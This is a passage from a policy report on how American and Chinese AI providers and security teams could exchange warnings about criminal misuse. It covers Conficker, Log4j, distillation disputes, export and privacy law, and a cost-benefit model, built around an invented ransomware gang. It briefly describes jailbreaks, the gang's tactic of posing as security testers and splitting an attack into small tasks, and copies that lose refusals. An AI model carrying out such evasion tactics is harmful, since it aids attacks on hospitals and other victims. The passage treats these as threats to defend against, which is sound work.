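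Police are also likely to act late. The American provider caught the gang on 1 March, two weeks before anyone in Ohio lost a file. It could have told the FBI that day, and the FBI could have told Beijing, but there was no victim or known loss to report yet, only some banned accounts and what their users had tried to do. A busy police force would probably give such a report low priority, while a security team at the Chinese provider could have started looking for the gang the next morning.

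## Working through technical teams and companies

Computer security teams warn each other about attacks every day without asking a government first, and a warning can cross a border within hours. Rivals have sometimes taken part. In 2009 China's domain registry helped a mostly American group contain one of the largest computer worms of its time. Cooperation has gone much worse when a warning described an unfixed software flaw, because the recipient can use the warning to attack.

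### How a warning travels

Most large companies and most countries have a response team for computer security incidents. China's national team is called CNCERT, and the American one belongs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Suppose a bank's team in Chicago finds malware that is controlled from a server in Shanghai. The team can seek help without going through a judge or a justice ministry. It can write directly to the company that rents out the server and ask it to switch the server off. If the company doesn't answer, the team can ask CNCERT to pass the message on.

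Teams find each other through published contact addresses, private mailing lists and associations. The best-known association is the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which began in 1990 after an early computer worm. By 2019 it had 492 teams in 92 countries, according to Fierce Telecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*.

The useful part of a warning is usually a list of indicators, which are technical traces of an attack or attacker. An indicator may be a web domain that malware contacts, the internet address of a criminal's server, or a file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents. A careful sender adds when it saw the trace, what the attacker used it for and how sure it is, because an address that a criminal uses today may belong to a legitimate business next month. The recipient can search its own network for the same traces in minutes.

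Senders show how far a warning may travel with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that FIRST maintains.

| Label | Who may see the warning |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who received it |
| Amber+Strict | Others in their organisation who need to know |
| Amber | Others in their organisation, and its clients, who need to know |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
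| Clear | Anyone |

The labels have no legal force. If a team ignores one, other teams may stop sending it warnings. Losing those warnings matters to a company that depends on them, but that risk will not stop a government from ordering the company to hand over a warning.

Warnings move faster than formal requests for evidence, mainly because they require less. A security team that sends a warning is sharing information it already has, and the recipient decides what to do about it on its own systems. The warning doesn't have to meet a court's standards of evidence, so the team can send it while still investigating.

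### Blocking the Conficker worm

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had fixed the flaw a month earlier, but many people had not installed the fix, and the worm infected millions of computers. Every day, each infected computer used a formula to generate 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author knew the formula too, and only had to register one of that day's names and put new instructions there.

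Researchers took the Conficker worm apart and worked out its formula for generating domain names, so they could register the names before the author did. The security company FireEye had tried this against another criminal network in late 2008, but could not afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and the criminals regained control. By January 2009 a firm called Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker names a day and running short of money. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how the firm turned to ICANN, the American non-profit that coordinates the world's domain names. ICANN waived its fees. On 3 February security researchers, domain companies and the FBI met in Atlanta to organise what became the Conficker Working Group.

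Some of the names ended in .cn, so the group needed China's registry, CNNIC, which has close ties to the government. ICANN staff helped the researchers approach it. According to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review for the US Department of Homeland Security, members prepared the request carefully and worried about the answer. The Chinese authorities agreed soon after a public holiday. On 12 February, nine days after the Atlanta meeting began, Microsoft announced the group and named CNNIC among its main contributors. By then the group had secured every name the worm would generate for the next ten days. Some analysts told The Rendon Group that China had even taken over names already in use without checking who owned them, which would have caused an outcry in most countries.

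The group also used the blocked names to count the infected computers. It pointed the names at its own servers, known as sinkholes, so that each infected computer revealed its internet address when it asked for instructions. The group kept most of this data at Georgia Tech, a university that competing companies accepted as neutral. China ran its own sinkhole, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict within the group. Both sides had reason to be careful with the data. An infected computer anywhere in the world might contact a .cn name, so the Chinese data would have included vulnerable machines in America, and the Georgia Tech data would have included some in China.

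The worm's author responded with a new version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 names a day across more than a hundred countries' domains. ICANN had less than three weeks to persuade all the registries running those domains to help. Some wanted a court order before they would block names, and one accused ICANN of threatening it. The great majority cooperated, and on 1 April the group blocked every name. But the new version also let infected computers pass updates directly to each other, and a week later the author used this to install software that sent spam and frightened people into buying fake security products.

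The Rendon Group interviewed fifteen members of the working group, and those members and others commented on a draft of the review. All but one of the fifteen thought the working group had at least partly succeeded in slowing the worm and keeping its author from using it for a major attack. But they were judging their own work, and the worm's author does not seem to have tried very hard. Members were blunter about the cleanup of infected computers, which one called an "absolute failure". At least five million machines were still infected, and nobody had identified the worm's author.

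Several members thought the US government should support such groups rather than lead them, because American leadership would make cooperation with other countries more political. The government barely took part in this case. Its response team joined the group's mailing list only in mid-March, and most members who discussed the matter complained that officials took information without sharing any in return. The government's small role may have made it easier for CNNIC to help, since the request came from engineers and a non-profit organisation.

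### The joint report on spam

Two years later, Chinese and American specialists tried to cooperate when there was no emergency. The EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and the Internet Society of China brought together 34 experts for about fifty meetings on spam. Companies such as Google, AT&T, Tencent and China Telecom sent people. Zhou Yonglin, who led the Chinese side, also ran operations at CNCERT, China's national response team.

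Rauscher and Zhou (2011) explain in *Fighting Spam to Build Trust* why the team chose spam. It made up about 90 percent of all e-mail, carried viruses and fraud, and cost network companies in both countries money. It was also a modest enough problem for a first attempt. The team could also agree to define spam as electronic messages that the recipient did not ask for and that the sender distributes widely and in large numbers, which avoided any argument about what the messages said.

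The experts recommended that e-mail and network companies in the two countries set up a forum for regular cooperation and voluntarily adopt 46 practices that some companies already used. One was to make businesses that send bulk e-mail register as such. Another was to use cross-border "feedback loops," which notify a network when people abroad mark its customers' messages as spam. The experts also suggested voluntary agreements between countries to shut down sources of spam.

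At the meetings, the Chinese experts complained that some American anti-spam organisations were biased against Chinese internet addresses and did not explain their decisions properly. A company whose e-mail is blocked abroad has little reason to help the people blocking it unless it can ask why. The Americans had expected the Chinese experts to want government intervention, but the Chinese also preferred to let companies lead. They doubted, however, that voluntary measures would work without penalties for spammers.

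There is little public evidence of what companies did with the recommendations. In Dark Reading's *U.S., China Team To Fight Spam*, Rauscher described the project as the first instalment of a larger initiative between the countries. Mutual Internet Practices Association's *China Anti-Spam Initiative* (2004) records an earlier meeting in California, where the Internet Society of China and anti-spam workers discussed how China handled complaints. Nearly seven years later, experts were still recommending a regular forum. Companies responding to Conficker had a list of names to block and a deadline for blocking them, whereas each company in the spam project could decide whether and when to act.

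### Huawei's suspension from FIRST

Technical teams can lose touch because of a government decision unrelated to their work. In 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List. American companies generally need a licence to export technology to listed companies, and e-mailing technical information can count as an export. In September FIRST suspended Huawei's membership to comply with the rules, as TechNode (2019) reported. FIRST did not accuse Huawei's response team of misusing anything, and said it would work with the company and the Commerce Department to resolve the problem.

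Huawei builds phone networks and devices that people use in many countries, so a weaker response team at Huawei could leave many of its customers less safe. In June 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce let American companies work with Huawei on technical standards without a licence, so that they would keep their influence in the bodies that write them. Incident response deserves a similar exemption, because a company cannot wait for a licence before warning others about an attack if the licence takes weeks.

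Alibaba, another Chinese company, was a member of FIRST when Huawei was suspended, so the association had not cut off China as a whole. In March 2022, the month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST also temporarily suspended Kaspersky, a Russian security company that had been a member of the Conficker Working Group in 2009. Kaspersky objected that the suspension undermined the trust on which such work depends (Kaspersky ICS CERT, *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension*, 2022). AI providers that relied on one international association to pass on warnings could lose a Chinese member just as suddenly, so they would be wise to keep direct contacts as well.

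### China's 48-hour rule and the Log4j flaw

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software usually tell its maker privately and keep quiet until there is a fix. Until then, anyone else who learns of the flaw may be able to break into every system that uses the software.

A Chinese rule that took effect on 1 September 2021 adds the government to this exchange. Companies that provide network products, which include a good deal of software, must report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rule also forbids people to give details of a flaw to anyone abroad except the product's provider, according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*. A Chinese researcher can still tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, but cannot give the details to a foreign response team. The two-day deadline remains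 in force, according to Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*.

The ministry can use these reports to protect Chinese networks, but observers abroad worry that it may also pass them to government hackers before the flaws are fixed. Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022) note in *Dragon tails* that Chinese agencies have faced accusations of taking flaws from national databases and hacking contests for this purpose. The United States also keeps some flaws secret for its own hackers, after officials weigh the benefits against the danger to the public. But that process covers flaws the government already knows about, whereas the Chinese rule requires companies to report theirs.

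Alibaba Cloud soon got into trouble over a report it had made abroad. On 24 November 2021 one of its engineers, Chen Zhaojun, e-mailed the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that supports Log4j, about a flaw in the program. Log4j is free software that records activity on a computer system, and developers had built it into thousands of other products. An attacker could take over many of these products by getting them to record a specially written line of text. On some Minecraft servers, an attacker could do this by typing the line into the chat. Apache was reviewing possible fixes within five days. On 9 December Chen warned Apache that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, and Apache rushed out its fix the next day.

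Alibaba told the ministry only on 13 December, according to a Chinese government statement in the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official American inquiry. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership that shares information about security threats. *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*, in the state-run Global Times, quoted experts who called the suspension a warning to other technology companies. Alibaba said it had followed industry practice and had not at first realised how serious the flaw was, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Concedes It Was Slow to Report Software Bug* (2021).

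The ministry may not have punished Alibaba under the new rule. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry more likely relied on a clause in the partnership contract. The American board found no official explanation, and the Chinese government did not answer the board's question about a penalty. Alibaba did not make Log4j, so the two-day deadline may not have applied. But if Alibaba had reported the flaw within two days, the ministry would have known about it for two weeks before Apache released a fix.

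The board feared that the case would discourage Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to foreign companies. Scott and colleagues looked for this effect in public records from Apple, Microsoft and three other software suppliers. They found that regulation could reduce reporting in some circumstances, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than they had expected. The data were messy because suppliers credit researchers in different ways, and the data covered less than a year after the rule took effect. The rule may have done more damage by making foreign companies less willing to share flaws with Chinese ones.

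### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

When Microsoft publishes a fix, attackers study it to find the flaw, then target computers that have not installed it. Since 2008, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has therefore given selected security firms details of flaws shortly before the fixes come out, so they can have protection ready for their customers. Members promise not to leak the details or take part in attacks.

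In March 2012, days after Microsoft fixed a flaw in Remote Desktop, a Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere, code for exploiting the flaw appeared on a Chinese website. Microsoft investigated, and in May it expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, from its programme for sharing details of flaws early, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. According to press reports, Microsoft suspected in 2021 that other Chinese members had leaked details of flaws in its Exchange e-mail software before a wave of break-ins. Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code* (2025) quotes Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro as saying that past leaks from the programme were associated with Chinese companies.

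In July 2025, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, to break into dozens of government agencies and companies. Microsoft investigated whether someone in the programme had leaked the flaws. That month it restricted members in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", according to a spokesperson quoted in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025).

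About a dozen Chinese firms belonged to Microsoft's programme for giving security companies early notice of software flaws, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*. Microsoft no longer sends them "proof-of-concept" code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. They now receive a general written description when Microsoft releases the fix, rather than earlier. Their customers, mostly in China, may have to wait longer for protection.

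A leak is hard to prove, because hackers can find the same flaw on their own. But the Chinese rule was a problem for Microsoft even without proof of a leak, since a Chinese firm could keep every promise it made to Microsoft and still have to tell the ministry what it had learned. Unlike the 2012 expulsion, which punished one firm for what it had done, the 2025 restrictions also affected firms that may have done nothing wrong.

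### What a recipient could do with the information

The Log4j case became much easier to handle once the flaw was public. CISA issued guidance within a day, and security teams around the world used Twitter to share indicators and new variants of the attack. Within five days the internet company Cloudflare was seeing 400 attempts a second to exploit the flaw, so keeping quiet about it no longer protected anyone. Companies also gave CISA 17 analyses days before publishing them, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board.

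In a note on laws that make companies report attacks, Scott and colleagues explain why information about past attacks is less dangerous to share. The attackers already know how to get in, so a report on what they did teaches others little that they could use, at least if the government is careful about what it publishes. Before an attack, only a few people may know about a flaw. If one of them tells a hostile government, that government can exploit it until users install a fix.

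The Conficker domain names fit this explanation well. They were useful for blocking the worm but did not let China command the infected computers, because the worm accepted only instructions carrying its author's digital signature. The Chinese and American sides came into conflict over the sinkhole data, which came from an attack already under way but was also a list of computers with weak security. The group knew that criminals could use it to choose targets. The most important question is therefore whether the recipient could use the information to attack someone, and whether an attack has begun is only a rough guide to that.

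The same test applies to reports of AI misuse. If an American provider tells a Chinese one that a ransomware gang has been using certain e-mail addresses and servers, the Chinese provider can look for the gang but learns little about how to attack anyone. A prompt that reliably makes a model explain how to build a weapon is more like an unpatched flaw, and it may work on several companies' models. The provider that finds such a prompt should fix its own model first and be very selective about whom it tells. It should also assume that Chinese authorities may read anything it sends to a Chinese company, however the message is labeled.

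The Conficker Working Group could calculate the worm's next domain names in advance, but AI providers would have no formula for predicting which account a gang will open next. The invented gang opened its Chinese accounts the day after it lost its American ones. A warning that took nine days, about as long as it took to bring in CNNIC, would still have reached the Chinese provider on 10 March, five days before the gang locked the hospital group's files in Ohio. But if the gang had used new e-mail addresses and servers for its Chinese accounts, the provider could have recognised it only if the warning included other identifying details.

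## Deciding what AI providers can safely and lawfully share

A warning detailed enough for a Chinese provider to recognise the hypothetical gang also gives that provider and its government more information they could misuse. American AI companies already exchange such details with each other. Exchanging them with Chinese companies is harder, partly because the two sides are in a dispute over copied models and partly because American, Chinese and European laws restrict sharing some of the most useful information.

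### What American companies already exchange

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models. Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about AI risks.

The agreement lets members share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The first is flaws in models, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats, such as who is attacking a member and the indicators of those attacks. The third is signs that a model has become capable of large-scale harm, for example by helping to make biological weapons. A company may use what it learns only for safety and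 security, so it could use a competitor's report to catch criminals but not to make its own chatbot more attractive to customers.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published about a year into the agreement, reports that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety procedures, and had improved their models as a result. The update gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much misuse the sharing has prevented.

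The Forum warns that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will bring penalties from regulators, help their competitors or get them sued. Its six members compete fiercely, but all answer to the American government. An American company and a Chinese one would have more reason to fear all three. The Forum plans to try sharing with AI companies that are not members. Moonshot and DeepSeek are advanced enough to qualify, but American companies now use the Forum to share information about them.

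### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and some also distill other companies' models. According to *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026), Elon Musk testified in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models and that AI companies generally distill each other's.

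The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is about covert copying of AI models, which often breaks the terms the customer accepted. For example, a copier might send a model thousands of hard science problems, ask it to explain its reasoning, and train another model on the explanations. Copying is hard to detect because honest customers make similar requests. The Forum considers copying a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because the copy can acquire the original's skill at hacking without learning to refuse criminals. The Forum's director told Congress that the danger grows when a company releases such a copy openly (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

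In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that the three American companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models. FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, instead describes the sharing as a plan the companies had announced.

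On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. He said that Moonshot ran a "sophisticated internal platform" for copying American models and switched between access methods to avoid detection, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), a report from The Next Web. He also accused the company of using Nvidia chips that American export controls keep from Chinese firms. But Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into Kimi K3, and researchers disagreed about whether the two release dates left enough time for it (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

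Sokhansanj thinks "theft" is the wrong word for distillation. The copier never obtains the teacher model's weights or code, and American law on copyright, patents and trade secrets fits the practice poorly. Using false identities to get around a ban is more clearly illegal. Sokhansanj also doubts that copying explains China's progress, because Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the exchanges to DeepSeek, which makes some of China's best models. The low count is a fair reason for caution, though Anthropic could count only exchanges from the accounts it detected.

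Whoever is right, the dispute makes it much harder to cooperate against criminals. Moonshot makes the best open-weight model and runs a hosted service, so it is one of the companies an American provider would most want to warn about a banned gang. But criminals and copiers leave similar traces, such as batches of accounts that one person controls or connections that hide the user's location. If the accusations are true and Anthropic explained to Moonshot how it had found the gang's accounts, Moonshot would learn how to hide its own accounts.

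Moonshot would also have reasons to hesitate. A U.S. House committee has advanced a bill that would allow sanctions over distillation, and anything Moonshot disclosed about its users or systems might be used as evidence for sanctions. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai describe the American companies' cooperation in the Forum as an effort to curb Chinese competitors, and Bloomberg described it similarly.

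Warnings about criminals should therefore go through a separate channel, run by people who do not work on distillation. Both sides would also need to promise not to use these warnings as evidence in the dispute. The Forum's list of permitted uses is a good model for that promise, although a government could override it, as it could the Traffic Light Protocol.

### Five levels of detail in a misuse report

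Hass and Chan suggest that the two countries share examples of prompts, outputs and patterns of behaviour, along with suspected aims and types of attacker. Some of these are much more dangerous to share than others, so the table ranks what a report might contain from least to most sensitive, using the invented gang as the example.

| Level | Example | Use to the recipient | Harm if it leaks | Legal obstacles |
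|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General trends | Ransomware gangs are using AI agents to sort stolen files | Deciding what to look for | Very little | Almost none |
| 2. Indicators | The gang's server addresses and the fingerprint of its malware | Searching its own records for the same traces | The gang learns that someone has noticed it | Few |
| 3. Descriptions of method | The gang claims to be testing a client's security and splits the attack into small tasks | Detecting the gang after it changes servers | Other criminals copy the method or learn what providers watch for | Mainly export controls |
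| 4. Account data | E-mail addresses, phone numbers, payment details and log-in times | Finding the gang's new accounts | A government or criminal can identify the users, who may be innocent | Privacy and data-transfer laws |
| 5. Prompts and outputs | Full conversations, including a working jailbreak | Testing its own model against the same attack | Readers get a working attack and perhaps the victims' data | Nearly all the laws discussed below |

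Less sensitive information is sometimes more useful. A Chinese provider trying to find the gang the day after its ban would gain most from account data. The full conversations would help it fix its model later, but a description of the method might help nearly as much. The American provider could say that the gang posed as security testers without sharing the exact words that worked. The Forum's members do exchange jailbreaks, because they trust each other more than an American company would trust a Chinese one.

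E-mail addresses are at the fourth level because privacy laws generally treat them as personal data, even though security teams share the ones criminals use as indicators. Providers could instead exchange fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the addresses. The Chinese provider would compute the codes for its own customers' addresses and look for matches, without receiving a readable list of other people's addresses. This gives only weak protection, because a police force with a list of dissidents' addresses could also compute their codes and find out which of them an American company had reported.

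A provider also has to choose which cases to report. Meserole advises the American channels to concentrate on information that recipients can act on, because too much technical detail can hide the important warnings. This focus matters even more between companies that use different languages and have little experience of each other's work.

### American laws on sending data to China

Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted deals that give China and five other countries large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data. For linked identifiers, such as an e-mail address and the internet address its owner uses, the rule applies to data on more than 100,000 Americans in a year. For health and financial data the threshold is 10,000. A report on a few dozen of the gang's accounts would be far below either number, but a company that sent China its whole list of banned users might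 exceed one. The rule mainly covers commercial deals. A free warning may not count as one, but a promise of warnings in return could make that less clear.

The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, which took effect in June 2024, applies however few people's data is shared. It forbids data brokers to provide Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to any company based there. A data broker is roughly a business that supplies, for something of value, information about people that it did not collect from them directly. An AI provider that shares its own customers' details is probably not a data broker. But the gang may have pasted the Ohio hospital's patient records into its conversations with the model. The provider did not collect those records from the patients, so it could count as a data broker if it shared them, and it should remove them before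 it sends anything.

If the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, a provider may give private companies account records but generally not the content of messages, which is much like the rule for foreign police. It may share content if the user consents or if the provider needs to protect its own rights or property. A provider could write consent into its terms of use, but it would find it harder to argue that sending a conversation to a competitor in Beijing protects its own property.

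Export controls depend more on the technical content and who receives it. American rules on hacking technology make exceptions for reporting software flaws and responding to cyberattacks, which should help with descriptions of the gang's methods. These exceptions don't help if the recipient is on the Entity List, the blacklist that led FIRST to suspend Huawei. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, to the list in January 2025, so an American provider would generally need a licence to send it unpublished technical information, even about a gang that both companies wanted to stop. Conversations about making toxins or dangerous pathogens could be subject to separate controls whichever company received them.

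Meserole asked Congress in June 2026 for clearer guidance on what companies can share under export control and antitrust law. That request was about sharing within the industry, where the Forum has had lawyers working on the problem for years. A company that wanted to warn a Chinese provider would have even less guidance.

### Antitrust law

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts automatically condemn some, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by their effects on competition. Lawfare notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models already on the market, possibly because they worried about regulators.

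Sharing a gang's server addresses is unlikely to break antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that this was true of sharing cybersecurity information. Their assurance did not cover details of a company's business or prices, which FDD fears reports on distillation could contain. A report about a ransomware gang can easily leave those details out. Companies would take a bigger risk by agreeing to refuse the same customer, who could accuse them of a boycott. The sender should therefore let the recipient investigate and decide for itself.

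Companies have had less official guidance since late 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. The agencies were consulting on new guidelines in May 2026, when the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, urged them to include AI safety and security.

Another protection may lapse within days. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share indicators of cyberattacks. A stopgap measure keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026, and industry groups want it extended to 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech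 (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

Renewing the act would only partly help. The act covers attacks on computers, so it would protect a warning about the gang but perhaps not one about a dating scam or a nerve agent. It also doesn't protect sharing with a "foreign power", which includes any company a foreign government directs and controls. The leading Chinese AI developers are mostly private companies, but an American provider's lawyers would still have to consider how much Beijing controls them.

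In July 2026 a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced a bill to protect AI developers that cooperate in good faith on security risks. According to the Office of Senator Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), current law protects sharing information about cyber threats but has no equivalent for AI threats. Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. The bill's sponsors present it as a response to Chinese distillation, so they probably did not mean it to cover warnings to Moonshot.

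A business review letter might work better. A company describes its plan to the Justice Department, which replies whether it would challenge the plan in court. Several of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) recommended guidance of this kind, and most opposed a special exemption. They were asked about AI companies agreeing to slow down development, which restrains competition much more than warning each other about criminals does, so if a letter could work for that kind of agreement, it should also work for sharing warnings.

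### Chinese and European laws

A Chinese provider that wants to warn an American one has to consider China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. Regulators relaxed its rules on sending data abroad in March 2024. A company that sends ordinary personal data on fewer than 100,000 people in a year now usually needs no formal procedure. The provider could therefore send a few dozen of the gang's e-mail addresses. Bank details count as sensitive data, and to send even one person's, the company must normally file a standard contract with the regulator or obtain a certificate. It must also normally tell the people concerned who will receive their data abroad, which would alert the gang.

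The Data Security Law requires a stricter official review for "important" data, meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked. Under the 2024 rules, a company can treat data as ordinary unless the authorities have told the company or announced publicly that it is important. Information about an attack on a power grid would be more likely to need the stricter review than information about a dating scam.

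The same law's ban on giving data to foreign police without approval is a bigger obstacle. An American provider cannot promise to keep a Chinese report from the FBI, because a court could order it to hand the report over. Chinese regulators might then accuse the Chinese company of indirectly helping foreign police. Until Beijing approves an arrangement, a cautious Chinese company will probably send trends and indicators at most.

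European law also applies if the report contains data on people in the European Union. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company can send personal data to China only with safeguards, usually a contract, and must check whether Chinese law would undermine those safeguards. In May 2025 Ireland's data regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly for letting staff in China see European users' data without adequate protection. The regulation also restricts how private companies handle data about criminal offences, which could well cover a report that accuses a named person of extortion. American and Chinese providers could avoid most of these problems by leaving Europeans' account data out of their reports.

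### The risks of cooperating with a rival

A misuse report can be lawful but still unwise to share. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) identifies four risks of joint research, and the same list is useful for checking what a misuse report contains.

Cooperation risks making AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. Sharing misuse reports would rarely do this, because they describe what criminals have done with existing models.

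Cooperation could also help a rival catch up. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of "think step by step", a simple instruction that made models much better at many tasks. Sharing a criminal's prompts might reveal a similar trick. The model's answers could also be used to train a rival's model, though one gang's conversations would add little compared with the millions that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies of collecting.

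The third risk is exposing secrets that aren't about AI. Bucknall and colleagues note that a joint study of AI-assisted cyberattacks might require each country to reveal weaknesses in its own infrastructure. A full account of the gang's attack could show a foreign government how to get into the Ohio hospital's network. The sender should leave out the victim's name and any flaw the victim has not yet fixed.

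Finally, a malicious partner could exploit cooperation, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use. It could also send false reports to get an honest customer banned. Providers can reduce these risks by exchanging plain text instead of building a shared system, and by checking each report against their own records before acting.

Bucknall and colleagues found shared protocols and research on verification less risky than shared infrastructure or joint testing. Their examples of protocols include a common definition of an AI incident and rules on what information to share with whom. American and Chinese providers could therefore agree on a standard report form before they exchange any reports. This would reveal very little and would test whether the two sides can reach an agreement.

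The form would also limit what each side could learn from later misuse reports. The Open Skies Treaty, which let rival militaries fly over each other's territory, allowed only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, so each country knew in advance how much its rival could see. If the form had fields for server addresses and file fingerprints but none for conversations, each side would likewise know in advance what a report could reveal.

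### An illustrative calculation

The decision to share can be written as a comparison. A provider should send a report when

*p* × *H* > *q* × *C*

where *p* is the chance that the report stops the harm, *H* is the size of that harm, *q* is the chance that the report leaks or the recipient misuses it, and *C* is what that would cost. The numbers below are invented. They suppose that the gang's attacks in Ohio and Zhejiang would cause $20 million of damage.

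| | Indicators only | Indicators plus full prompts and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping the attacks (*p*) | 10% | 12% |
| Harm prevented (*H*) | $20 million | $20 million |
| **Expected benefit** | **$2 million** | **$2.4 million** |
| Chance of a leak or misuse (*q*) | 30% | 30% |
| Cost of a leak or misuse (*C*) | $1 million | $50 million |
| **Expected cost** | **$0.3 million** | **$15 million** |

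The chance of success is low in both columns because the gang may use new servers for its Chinese accounts or switch to a downloaded model. The harm from a leak is much greater in the second column because other criminals could use the jailbreak.

With these numbers, the provider should send the indicators but withhold the conversations. Even if the indicators were certain to leak, the expected cost would be $1 million, half the benefit of sending them. Including the conversations would add $0.4 million of benefit but put another $49 million at risk. That would be worthwhile only if the chance of a leak were below about 0.8 percent, and no American company could be that confident about a report it sent to China.

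The result depends on the invented figures, and a provider would have to guess the real ones. The provider could be wrong about *p* by a factor of five and still reach the same decision about the conversations. The margin is smaller for indicators. If the chance of stopping the attacks were 1 percent instead of 10, the benefit would fall to $0.2 million and the report would not be worth sending. The chance could easily be that low for a late report, or for one about servers that the gang has abandoned.

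The calculation also leaves out how gains and losses are divided. Sharing benefits the hospital and the factory, while the provider bears much of the loss from a leak, including any fines and lawsuits. A company that considered only its own interests might withhold the indicators even though sharing them would do more good than harm. Legal protection for narrow reports would reduce the provider's potential losses.

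### The case against sharing

Someone who opposes sharing anything with Chinese companies could accept the calculation for one report and still object to a hundred. Each report reveals a little about what American providers can detect. A Chinese ministry might eventually compare the reports with what its own hackers did and work out which activities go unnoticed. Providers' staff would probably also make mistakes, and a single conversation sent by accident could do more damage than many careful reports.

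Chinese companies might also give little in return, and an American company has no way to check how they use a warning. Sharing carries political risk at home too, since an executive who approved a lawful report to Moonshot after Kratsios's accusation might have to defend that decision before Congress.

The usual reply is that narrow reports reveal very little. The gang's server addresses are already visible to every computer it attacks, and American companies publish longer accounts of misuse that Chinese officials can read. Even a hundred reports would reveal less than feared, because both sides would almost certainly leave out state-linked cases. A Chinese ministry that found none of its hackers in the reports could not tell whether the American company had missed them or chosen not to mention them.

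An American provider can also benefit from sending a warning even if it gets none in return. If the Chinese provider had closed the gang's accounts before the attack in Ohio, that might have protected Americans.

This reply works for trends, indicators and carefully written descriptions of method. It is much weaker for account data, where a mistake could expose a dissident, and it fails for full conversations. It also doesn't reduce the political risk, which depends more on who receives the report than on what it contains. Only the US government can do that, for instance by stating publicly that American providers may send indicators of ransomware and fraud to named Chinese companies. Beijing would need to give its own companies similar permission before they could safely reply.

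## Acting on a warning: hosted models and downloadable models

Suppose both governments have given this permission, and the American provider's warning reaches the Chinese provider on 2 March 2027, the day the invented gang opens its new accounts. The Chinese provider can find the accounts, restrict or close them, and tell the police, perhaps within a day. No company can do any of this once the gang is running a downloaded model.

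### Checking the report and finding the accounts

The Chinese provider should first confirm that the American company sent the warning, since anyone can imitate a company's e-mails. It can then search its own records for the traces listed in the warning, such as the address of a server that the gang uses.

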